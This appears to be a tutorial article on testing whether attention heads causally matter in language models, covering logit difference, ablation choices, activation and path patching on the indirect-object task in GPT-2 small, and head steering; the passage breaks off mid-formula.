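# Testing whether an attention head causally matters: steering, logit difference and causal mediation analysis

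## Attention heads, logits and the question of causal use

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its behaviour. In language models, one of the parts researchers study most is the attention head, a small unit that copies information from one place in a text to another. Large models have thousands of heads, and papers often credit a behaviour, such as finding a fact in a long document, to a few of them. This is a causal claim, because it implies that the model's answer would have been different if those heads had produced a different output. Experimenters test the claim by changing the heads' output and checking whether the answer changes.

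### From a head to a probability

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Much of the research on attention heads uses GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 that is tiny by present standards. It has 12 layers, and its vectors are 768 numbers long. Each layer contains 12 attention heads (144 in all), followed by an MLP, a feed-forward network that works on each token position separately.

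Heads and MLPs add to the vector at a position rather than overwriting it. The running total is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way the layers affect one another.

Write $x_j$ for the residual stream at position $j$ when it reaches a head. The head first computes a value vector $W_V x_j$ for each position, which in GPT-2 small has 64 numbers. It then computes attention weights $A_{ij}$, which sum to one and set how much position $i$ takes from each position $j$ up to and including itself. These weights come from matching a "query" vector at $i$ against a "key" vector at $j$. The head averages the value vectors using the weights, and a matrix $W_O$ turns the 64 numbers back into 768, ready to join the stream:

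$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j$$

Most code does the last step for all twelve heads at once, by stacking their 64-number results into one long vector and multiplying it by a single large output projection. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to cutting the large matrix into twelve slices, multiplying each head's result by its own slice, and adding up the products. Each head's contribution is therefore a separate term in a sum, and an experimenter can delete or replace it without changing the outputs of the other eleven heads in the layer. Later layers take the altered stream as input, so their outputs may change.

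In the formula, the attention weights determine where a head reads, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it writes.

After the last layer, the model rescales the vector at the final position (a step known as layer normalisation) and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector $u_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary. The result is a logit $z_t$, the raw score for that token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

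$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between logits matter. Most experiments on heads therefore track the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer.

### The running example

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect object identification (IOI). Two names appear, one is repeated, and the correct completion is the other. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) chose it in *Interpretability in the Wild* because it uses ordinary English and a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output the one that remains. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3%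 of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, replacing the outputs of heads with those from sentences with unrelated names, and found 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, the first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counting from zero. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.

| Group | Heads | Reported role |
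|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about a token to the position just after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repeat |
| Induction heads | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Detect the same repeat by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
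| Name movers | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and raise the logit of that name |
| Negative name movers | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their logits |
| Backup name movers | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over the copying if an experimenter removes the name movers |

The evidence behind these labels is uneven, but it is strong for the name movers. Wang and colleagues fed the vectors for many different names through each name mover's value and output matrices. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head. They left out several checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. They could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and they describe as speculation their suggestion that the negative name movers hedge the model's predictions.

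### How researchers nominate heads

Testing every head is feasible in GPT-2 small but takes a lot of compute in a model with thousands of heads, so most studies start from a shortlist. The methods that produce shortlists take little compute, but each can pick out a head that the model doesn't rely on.

The oldest method is to look at the attention weights. At the final "to", the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary", but this alone does not show that they supply the answer. For some years, researchers drew roughly that kind of conclusion from attention maps. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace criticized the practice in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They searched for attention weights that were as different as possible from a model's real ones but left its output almost unchanged, and they often found them. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention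 is not not Explanation* (2019) that this is weaker evidence than it seems. On some datasets, a model with frozen attention weights did just as well as one with learned weights. If attention contributed so little on those datasets, changing the weights would be expected to have little effect.

A simpler problem is that a head's output depends on the vectors being weighted as well as the attention weights, as the formula for the output shows. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) pointed out that a position with a high weight adds little if the vector it supplies is short. The vector's direction matters too. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate this with a question whose answer is "Yuki" and a passage that places Yuki by the Eiffel Tower. One head gives the tower 0.30 of its attention but writes almost nothing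 in the direction of "Yuki", while another gives it 0.08 and adds 1.3 to the logit of the answer.

Gema and colleagues then compared shortlists of heads on Qwen3-8B, using questions about a fact buried in a long text. They disabled heads by fixing each head's queries at an average value, and scored answers by overlap with a reference answer. The intact model scored 0.401. It scored 0.292 without the top 50 heads from a standard attention-based ranking, and zero without the top 50 from a ranking based on what heads write. I would not conclude from this that attention weights are a poor guide in general.

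The figure fell to 0.148 with a better-designed attention score, and on Gemma-3-27B that score picked out more damaging heads than the writing-based score.

Linear probes are another source of candidates. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to predict some property of the input, such as whether a name has occurred before. If a probe succeeds on a head's output, the information is decodable from that output, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that a vector can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. The researcher trained the probe to find the signal, but the rest of the network may have no component that does so.

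*Probing Classifiers* (2021) records an older view that a linear probe reveals features the model uses, while a more complex one may pick up features it doesn't. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed checking for use more directly, by removing a property from the representation and seeing whether the model gets worse at its task.

Checks of this kind have since found plenty of decodable information that has little causal effect. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small transformers on strings of nested brackets. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was, yet in the harder versions of the task, removing the directions that carried depth did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage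 points, compared with 1.4 for a random link. However, further experiments on the queries and keys showed that the depth and distance directions do help compute where the head attends, so the model used this information along one route but not another.

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) looked for signs of failure on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits the residual stream into thousands of features, few of them active at once. The best predictor of failure was a feature labeled "cryptographic keys". It fired when the object changing hands was "the keys", and the model got 42 of those 45 sentences wrong, compared with 19 of the other 255. Subtracting the feature from the stream reduced the number of correct answers on those 45 sentences from three to two, so the feature does not appear to disrupt the task.

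*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a linear probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Of the 100 features that the probe weighted most, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's true-or-false answer. Removing features from this overlap flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with about 6% for features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. The gap was narrower on held-out statements, at 12% against 8.5%. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) also found the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects. Some positions in the middle layers affected the answer even though a probe could barely read the count from them, so a researcher who shortlists by probe accuracy would miss them.

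Direct logit attribution gets closer to the answer itself. The final vector is a sum, so apart from the last rescaling the logit difference is a sum as well, with one term for each head:

$$h \cdot (u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}})$$

Here $h$ is the head's output at the last position. The calculation needs one run of the model and no training. It leaves out everything that happens between the head and the model's output.

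Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found that six of the eight heads in the third layer of a four-layer model cancel about 90% of the output of one first-layer head by writing its negative. Direct logit attribution still counts the cancelled output as part of the first-layer head's contribution. On a prompt about something in a cupboard, "either on the top or on the", the head appears to raise the logit for "bottom" relative to "top". When they replaced the head's input with unrelated text, this apparent contribution stayed the same, so the head can't have been working out the answer from the prompt.

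Direct attribution can also miss heads that matter. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in arithmetic, reports late heads in a Gemma model that have zero direct attribution but whose removal shifts the answer, because they act through later MLPs. The method also favours late layers, which are closer to the output. In the model that *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examined, the later half of the layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 components from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

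Even the ranking that did well on Qwen3-8B is a form of direct attribution, and it agrees poorly with a ranking made by testing each head's causal effect separately. The top ten heads in the two rankings have two in common on Qwen3-8B and three on Gemma-3-12B. Gema and colleagues therefore treat their list as a set of heads that matter together and make no claim about each head individually.

### Changing the head

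Unlike these methods, which observe the model as it normally runs, the causal test intervenes in the run. We first give the model the sentence about Mary and John and record the logits. We then run the same sentence again, but overwrite the output of one head, say 9.9, let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the new logits with the old. If 9.9 moves the name "Mary" to the output, overwriting it should shrink the gap between the logit for "Mary" and the logit for "John", unless something else in the model compensates.

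A researcher can replace the head's output with zero, an average, or the head's output on another sentence (ablation and patching), or push the original output in a chosen direction (steering). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two uses of the test. A researcher can change components one at a time to find which are involved, or change many at once to test an existing hypothesis. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann et al., 2024) places both within causal mediation analysis, a framework from statistics in which the difference in the model's output before and after the change is the component's indirect effect.

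Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, trace the field's move to this kind of test to the dispute over attention maps. Some of the first results were disappointing. Paul Michel, Omer Levy and Graham Neubig reported in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) that most layers of the models they tested needed only one head, although reducing one layer of a translation model to a single head lowered its BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, by at least 13.5 points. *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization* (2019) tested each head in a summarisation model and found none whose removal significantly changed the quality score, even among heads whose attention patterns were easy to interpret. The paper concluded that such heads do not affect performance. This conclusion is too strong, because other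 heads can compensate for a missing one, as the backup name movers do in GPT-2 small.

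## Deleting or replacing a head's output

An experimenter who overwrites a head's output has to choose where in the computation to overwrite it, at which token positions, and what value to replace it with. Each choice affects which heads appear to matter, and overwriting at the wrong point can invalidate a whole study.

### Where to overwrite a head

Write $r^k$ for the 64 numbers that head $k$ in a layer of GPT-2 small produces, and $W^k$ for its slice of the output projection. Stacking the twelve results into one vector of 768 numbers and multiplying by the whole projection gives the layer's total output:

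$$y = \begin{bmatrix} W^1 & W^2 & \cdots & W^{12} \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_{k=1}^{12} W^k r^k$$

Setting $r^k$ to zero deletes only the term $W^k r^k$. Experimenters usually do this with a hook, a function that runs at a chosen point in the model's computation and can change the values there. The hook has to act on the stacked vector before the projection.

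Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code in which the hook acted on $y$ instead. The projection has already mixed the heads, so every number in $y$ is a sum over all twelve, and zeroing 64 of those numbers does not remove one head. The mistake is easy to make because $y$ also has 768 numbers, so a slice of 64 looks like one head's output.

A layer with two heads and one number per head shows the problem. Suppose the heads produce 1 and 2, and the projection is

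$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 4 & -1 \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 4 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 4 \\ -2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 5 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

Removing the first head should leave the second head's term, (4, −2), but zeroing the first number of the output leaves (0, 2), which is neither head's contribution.

In GPT-2 small, the output projection matrix can be divided into a 12 × 12 grid of blocks, each 64 × 64. Column $k$ holds the weights that map head $k$'s output to all 768 coordinates, and row $k$ holds the weights that map all twelve heads' outputs to the $k$-th group of 64 coordinates. The correct ablation deletes column $k$. The faulty hook deletes row $k$ instead, so it removes only one of head $k$'s twelve blocks and also removes one block from each of the other eleven heads.

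Huang ran both versions on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using a task in which the model sees four random words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The effects of the two versions were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The results were similar in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative with 72 heads (r = 0.001, again with no overlap). Huang used only zero ablation and found the bug in one code base, so it isn't clear how many published results it affects. The bug is easy to rule out with tests like those in Huang's code, which check that the hook changes exactly one head's slice of the projection's input and that removing the hook restores the original output.

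Another reason to intervene just before the projection is that several heads share one set of keys and values in many newer models, so overwriting a value vector would alter every head that uses it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) avoids this by replacing each head's output after the attention step, where each head has a separate output.

The choice of token positions to overwrite depends on the claim being tested. The name movers in GPT-2 small act at the final "to", so a test of that role can overwrite their output at that position only. The duplicate-token heads act at the second "John", so a change at the last position would miss their effect. Overwriting a head at every position is a broader test, because it also blocks information that the head writes at earlier positions and later layers read from there. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*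 (2026) ablates heads at every position but patches them only at the last one, so its ablation and patching effects measure different things, even for the same head.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

It helps to split a head's output on a prompt $x$ into its average over some reference set of prompts and the deviation from that average, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does:

$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

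The common replacement values treat these parts differently.

| Replacement | What it removes | What it keeps or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $\mu$ and $\delta(x)$ | Keeps nothing |
| Mean | $\delta(x)$ | Keeps $\mu$ |
| Output on a random prompt $x'$ (resample) | $\delta(x)$ | Keeps $\mu$, adds $\delta(x')$ |
| Output on a matched prompt (patching) | Whatever differs between the two prompts | Keeps what the prompts share, adds the other prompt's version of the rest |

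Zero ablation is the simplest method and the hardest to interpret. Later layers may rely on the head's mean output $\mu$ as a constant, so zeroing the head can disrupt the model in ways unrelated to the prompt. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and used mean ablation instead.

Mean ablation preserves information that is common to all the sentences in the reference set. In every IOI sentence one name occurs twice, so an average over IOI sentences would still indicate that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". They also took a separate average for each sentence template, because the same position can hold a verb in one template and a name in another. The resulting average gives later layers information about the sentence's grammar but not about which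 name is repeated.

Resample ablation replaces a head's output with its real output on another prompt. This keeps the output realistic but introduces false information. If a name mover's replacement output comes from a sentence about Anna, it pushes the later layers towards "Anna". Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call this spoofing and distinguish it from deletion, which is the loss of the information the head was carrying. Replacing the output with zeros or a mean can also cause spoofing, if later layers respond as they would to some other input, or to a combination that never came up in training.

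To separate deletion from spoofing, Li and Janson introduced "optimal ablation", which replaces the output with a constant vector tuned by gradient descent to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the originals. A constant carries no information about the prompt, so the deletion is complete, and any extra damage from zeros, means or resampled outputs must come from spoofing. For the median component on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as means and 17.7% as much as resampled outputs. Most of the damage from a standard ablation of a typical head or MLP therefore comes from the replacement value.

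The choice of replacement distorts the ranking of components less than their absolute scores. Li and Janson compared each method with replacement by the head's output on a matched sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.590 for zeros, 0.825 for means, 0.828 for resampling and 0.907 for the optimal constant. However, both optimal ablation and mean ablation would give a score of zero to a head that writes the same vector on every prompt, even if the model could not work without that vector.

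In larger models, replacing a head's output with zeros or with its mean sometimes gives similar results. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads from Llama-3.1-8B lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 40.6% with zeros and 36.3% with means. This gap was smaller than the variation between random samples of the data. In *Thinking Sparks!*, however, the practical versions of mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. The study therefore used zeros instead, and treated a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads' complete output, including the constant part.

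Researchers who use averages must also choose token positions. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) replaces heads with their average output at the last token when the task is to follow a few examples. To measure how well the model predicts web documents, it uses averages from ordinary text at all positions.

### Patching between two prompts

Ablation tests what happens without a head's information. Activation patching is narrower because the experimenter chooses which piece of information to change. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from the same phrase in Italian shows where the model represents the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. Zeroing a component could disrupt the model's processing of either the language or the landmark.

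For the IOI task, take the usual sentence as the clean prompt and make a corrupted one by changing the second "John" to "Mary": "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to". The right answer is now "John". Both prompts have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up. A test of head 9.9 goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store the output of every head at every position. Researchers call this caching.
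2. Do the same with the corrupted prompt.
3. Run one of the prompts again. When the computation reaches head 9.9 at the last position, overwrite its output with the cached value from the other prompt.
4. Let the later layers compute from the altered residual stream, and record the logits for "Mary" and "John".

A full sweep repeats steps 3 and 4 for each of the 144 heads.

Step 3 can be done in two directions. Noising puts the head's corrupted output into the clean run. If the model stops preferring "Mary", the head's clean output was necessary for the behaviour. Denoising puts the head's clean output into the corrupted run. If the model goes back to "Mary", that output was sufficient to restore the behaviour. In terms of causal mediation analysis, noising estimates the head's natural indirect effect and denoising estimates its pure indirect effect.

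The two methods can give different results, even though each reverses what the other does. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two toy circuits. Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and the model answers correctly when the circuit outputs 1. The OR circuit outputs 1 if either head does, and the AND circuit outputs 1 only if both do.

| Run | A | B | A OR B | A AND B |
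|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clean, with A noised | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted, with A denoised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the OR circuit, noising either head alone changes nothing because the other still supplies a 1, so a researcher who only noised single heads would conclude that both are irrelevant. Denoising either head restores the answer completely. In the AND circuit, noising either head breaks the answer, but denoising only one head does not restore it because the other is still at 0.

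Noising A and B together would reveal the OR circuit, but the researcher has to know which pair to try, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. The model's name movers are close to a real example of an OR circuit. When Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed all three at once in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the logit difference changed by only 0.28 from its original 2.57, because the backup name movers took over.

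Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third type, the ADDER, in which each head contributes its own share of the output. Noising and denoising both detect an ADDER, so running both can distinguish the three types. A connection is labelled AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER if both do. This works only if the two searches are equally sensitive; otherwise some ADDER connections are mislabelled. Chen and colleagues also point out that most automated methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR circuits. In the language models they examined, OR connections typically joined backup routes for the same function, and AND connections joined routes with different functions that the model needed together.

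A successful denoising test can also miss earlier steps in the computation. For example, a model might complete "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", followed by a neuron that responds to the combination. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that denoising the neuron alone restores "Prize", because the neuron's clean value already includes the result of the copying. Denoising the head alone does nothing if "Peace" is still corrupted. The test therefore identifies the neuron, which all the relevant information passes through, but misses the head.

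For this reason, the layer where removal hurts most can differ from the layer where restoration helps most. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. For one of its heads, ablation had the largest effect in layer 0 and patching had the largest effect in layer 6.

Researchers also call whole circuits "sufficient", but test this differently. *A Implies B* (2024) examines how Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models solve small logic problems, such as working out whether C is true given that A or B implies C. To test necessity, the experimenters replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt with a different question. To test sufficiency, they left the proposed circuit alone, replaced everything outside it with values from the other prompt, and checked that the answer stayed roughly the same.

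### What the corrupted prompt can reveal

Patching can only find components whose output differs between the two prompts. A head that recognises English text, or that raises the logits of all names equally, gives the same output in both runs, so swapping one for the other has no effect. Each way of corrupting the IOI sentence therefore tests for something slightly different. The examples below follow a similar list by Heimersheim and Nanda. In the clean sentence, the names appear in the order "Mary … John … John".

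| Names in the corrupted sentence | What changes |
|---|---|
| Mary … John … Mary | Which name is the answer, and where it stands |
| John … Mary … Mary | Which name is the answer, but not where it stands |
| John … Mary … John | Where the answer stands, but not which name it is |
| Alice … Bob … Bob | The names, but not the pattern of repetition |
| Alice … Bob … Carol | The names, and whether any name repeats |

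Wang and colleagues used contrasts of this kind to find out what information the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers. They patched the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads on altered sentences into runs on the originals, where the logit difference was 3.55 before patching. With outputs from sentences that had random names in the same pattern, the difference fell to 2.45. When they kept the names but exchanged the positions of the first two, as in the third row of the table, it fell to −0.99, so the repeated name now had the higher logit. When they reversed both the repeated name and its position, it fell to −3.16.

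Wang and colleagues concluded from these and two further combinations that the heads send two signals, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself. The logit difference is roughly $2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$, where each $S$ is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for a reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 when the name is random. An experimenter who tried only random names would have seen a modest effect and missed the larger position signal.

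Another option is to add random (Gaussian) noise to the vectors that represent the key words at the model's input. This needs no second sentence and was popular in early work on how models recall facts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, were the first to systematically compare adding noise with swapping words. On 500 IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, they corrupted the second "John" by either adding noise to it or changing it to the other name. They then denoised one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average.

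Zhang and Nanda found different sets of heads with the two corruptions, whichever measure of the effect they used. With both, they missed the name movers 9.6 and 10.0. When they instead replaced the first two names with random ones and left the second "John" unchanged, they used the logit difference and found all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no S-inhibition heads. Neither experiment alone would have produced a complete list.

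Zhang and Nanda suspected that noise disrupted the circuit as well as removing information, because it put the model in states that had not occurred in training. On clean sentences, the name movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name. After a swap, the pattern was the same with the two names exchanged. After noise, they gave 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values closed the whole gap in logit difference between the corrupted and clean runs after a swap (a score of 1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but only about half of it after noise (0.49).

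Zhang and Nanda described this evidence as tentative, and it doesn't show that noise always exaggerates effects. For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, adding noise gave the middle MLP layers a peak effect two to five times higher than swapping words did. For addition and subtraction in the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, swapping gave a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. They recommended swapping wherever a suitable replacement word exists. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda wrote that researchers had largely stopped using noise, partly because the model sometimes still answers correctly when the noise is slightly weaker, so there is no lost performance to restore.

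Later studies deliberately design several corrupted prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) changes either the letter or the content of the correct option in multiple-choice questions, because a model has to both pick an answer and attach the right letter to it. In *A Implies B*, changing the question helped separate the roles of heads in Gemma-2-9B. The experimenters patched each head's queries, keys and values separately. Only the queries mattered for one head, which is consistent with it locating the relevant rule. Another head, for which only the values mattered, appears to attend to the same place whatever the question is and pass on the information there.

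### Testing one route between two heads

Ordinary patching changes everything downstream of a head. If overwriting head 8.6 lowers the logit difference, the experiment doesn't show whether 8.6 acts on the name movers, on some other head, or on the logits directly. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced in the IOI study, restricts the change to one of these routes.

To test the route from head 8.6 to the queries of head 9.9, the experimenter first caches a run on the clean sentence and a run on a sentence with three unrelated names. A third run uses the clean sentence, but gives 8.6 its output from the other sentence and holds every other head at its clean output. The MLPs compute as usual. The experimenter records the query that 9.9 forms in this run, inserts only that query into a final clean run, lets everything after it compute normally, and measures the logit difference.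 Holding the other heads fixed excludes routes through a third head, leaving only the influence of 8.6 on 9.9 through the residual stream and the MLPs. Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads this way.

Path patching can distinguish cases that ordinary patching cannot. Head A might affect the answer only through head B, or it might write to the logits directly while B reads A's output and amplifies or cancels it. The direct path from A to the logits has an effect only in the second case. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the technique to any set of paths, so that a researcher can test a hypothesis about a whole circuit at once.

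Some recent work uses the name for a looser procedure. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) changes the first head, records how the second head's output responds, and patches that response into a clean run without holding the other components fixed. The score includes any influence that travels through components between the two heads, so the paper does not claim that the heads communicate directly.

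## Steering a head along a direction

Steering adds a vector to a head's output, whereas ablation and patching replace the output. The vector moves the output towards the values the head produces on some other kind of prompt. The experimenter has to choose the vector's direction, its size, and where in the computation to add it.

### Building a direction for one head

Write $h$ for the vector a head produces just before the output projection (64 numbers in GPT-2 small). To build a direction, an experimenter records $h$ on two sets of prompts that differ in one property, usually at the last token. In the IOI task, these could be sentences whose answer is "Mary" and sentences whose answer is "John". The most common choice is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

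$$\theta = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}$$

The main alternative is to train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart and use its weights as the direction.

In an early comparison, the difference of means worked best. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) steered heads in LLaMA-7B towards true answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The steering strength was tuned separately for each direction. On a combined score for truthful and informative answers, the model got 30.5% unsteered, 31.2% when steered along random directions, 34.8% along the probe weights and 42.3% along the difference of means.

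A probe's weights and the difference of means can point in different directions. Suppose a head's output has two numbers. The first is the property plus some noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The class averages differ only in the first number, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). The best probe subtracts the second number from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1). Steering along those weights would also push the second number down, although the property never affects it. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter because it is the best direction for reading the property, and calls the difference of means a pattern because activations move along it when the property changes.

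The gap can be large in practice. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compared the weights of 150 probes on the residual streams of two models with the corresponding patterns, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The median was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The weights also varied more than the pattern when the training data changed. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found average similarities of 0.94 to 0.99 in three of four comparisons, and 0.80 in the fourth, where the two classes overlapped more. Some studies use a third option, the direction along which activations vary most. In an example in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), that direction is nearly perpendicular to the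 one that changes the behaviour.

The difference of means also has weaknesses. *Locus* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) points out that it includes every difference between the two sets of examples. If the true statements in a dataset are longer than the false ones, the "truth" direction will partly encode length. The two sets therefore need to be matched as carefully as the clean and corrupted prompts in patching. *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026) adds that an experimenter can compute such a direction for any head, even one with no effect on the output.

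### How far to push, and where

The steering rule that Li and colleagues used is

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \sigma \theta$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along $\theta$, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Heads differ in how widely their outputs vary, and $\sigma$ puts them on a common scale. The experimenters ranked heads by probe accuracy, a method of selection that later studies found unreliable, and steered the top 48 with $\alpha = 15$ at every generated token. A shift of 15 standard deviations takes a head far outside its normal range.

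Li and colleagues added the vector after the attention step and before the output projection $W_O$. Because the projection is linear, the edit adds the same vector, $\alpha \sigma W_O \theta$, to the residual stream for every prompt. They note that changing a bias term in each layer would make the edit permanent.

A successful additive steering edit shows that later layers respond to a direction along which the head's output varies, but it doesn't show that the model depends on this head to supply the signal. Later layers receive the same sum whether the experimenter adds the vector to the head's output or directly to the residual stream. Ablation or patching is needed to test whether the model depends on the head.

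Other studies measure $\alpha$ in different units. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses a fraction of the activation's own length. Residual streams vary in length between layers and models, so a fixed shift could be negligible in some and overwhelming in others. Another natural unit is the distance between the two class averages. An $\alpha$ of 15 in one paper can therefore be a smaller shift than an $\alpha$ of 1 in another. To compare methods fairly, Tallini and colleagues rescale the vectors each method adds to the residual stream so that their total length is the same across methods.

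Most researchers choose $\alpha$ by trying a range of values. Performance usually rises and then falls as $\alpha$ increases. In the TruthfulQA experiment, stronger steering made the model reply "I have no comment" to more questions, which is truthful but unhelpful. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) varied the strength from 1 to 20 for many personas and writing traits. The target trait was strongest at low to moderate values, while the text became steadily less coherent as the strength increased.

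Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain the rise and fall with a simplified model in which the logits are a linear function of the steered vector. Adding $\alpha v$ then raises the logit of each token $t$ by $\alpha m_t$, where $m_t$ measures how strongly $v$ promotes that token. The probabilities become

$$p_t(\alpha) = \frac{p_t(0)\, e^{\alpha m_t}}{\sum_s p_s(0)\, e^{\alpha m_s}}$$

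A token's probability rises with $\alpha$ as long as its $m_t$ is above the average $m_t$, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. As $\alpha$ grows, probability shifts to the most strongly promoted tokens, so the average rises and passes the $m_t$ of nearly every token in turn. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak first. Only the tokens with the highest $m_t$ keep rising, and they eventually take all the probability. Between these stages is a range of $\alpha$ where the target tokens have gained probability but the output has not yet collapsed. These predictions were tested on eleven language models.

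By contrast, the logit difference between two fixed tokens $a$ and $b$ changes by $\alpha(m_a - m_b)$ in this simplified model, so it can keep growing after both tokens have become very unlikely.

### Amplifying the head's own signal

The additive rule pushes a head the same way on every prompt. Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026), in *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, use a rule that depends on the input:

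$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \langle h - \mu, v \rangle v$$

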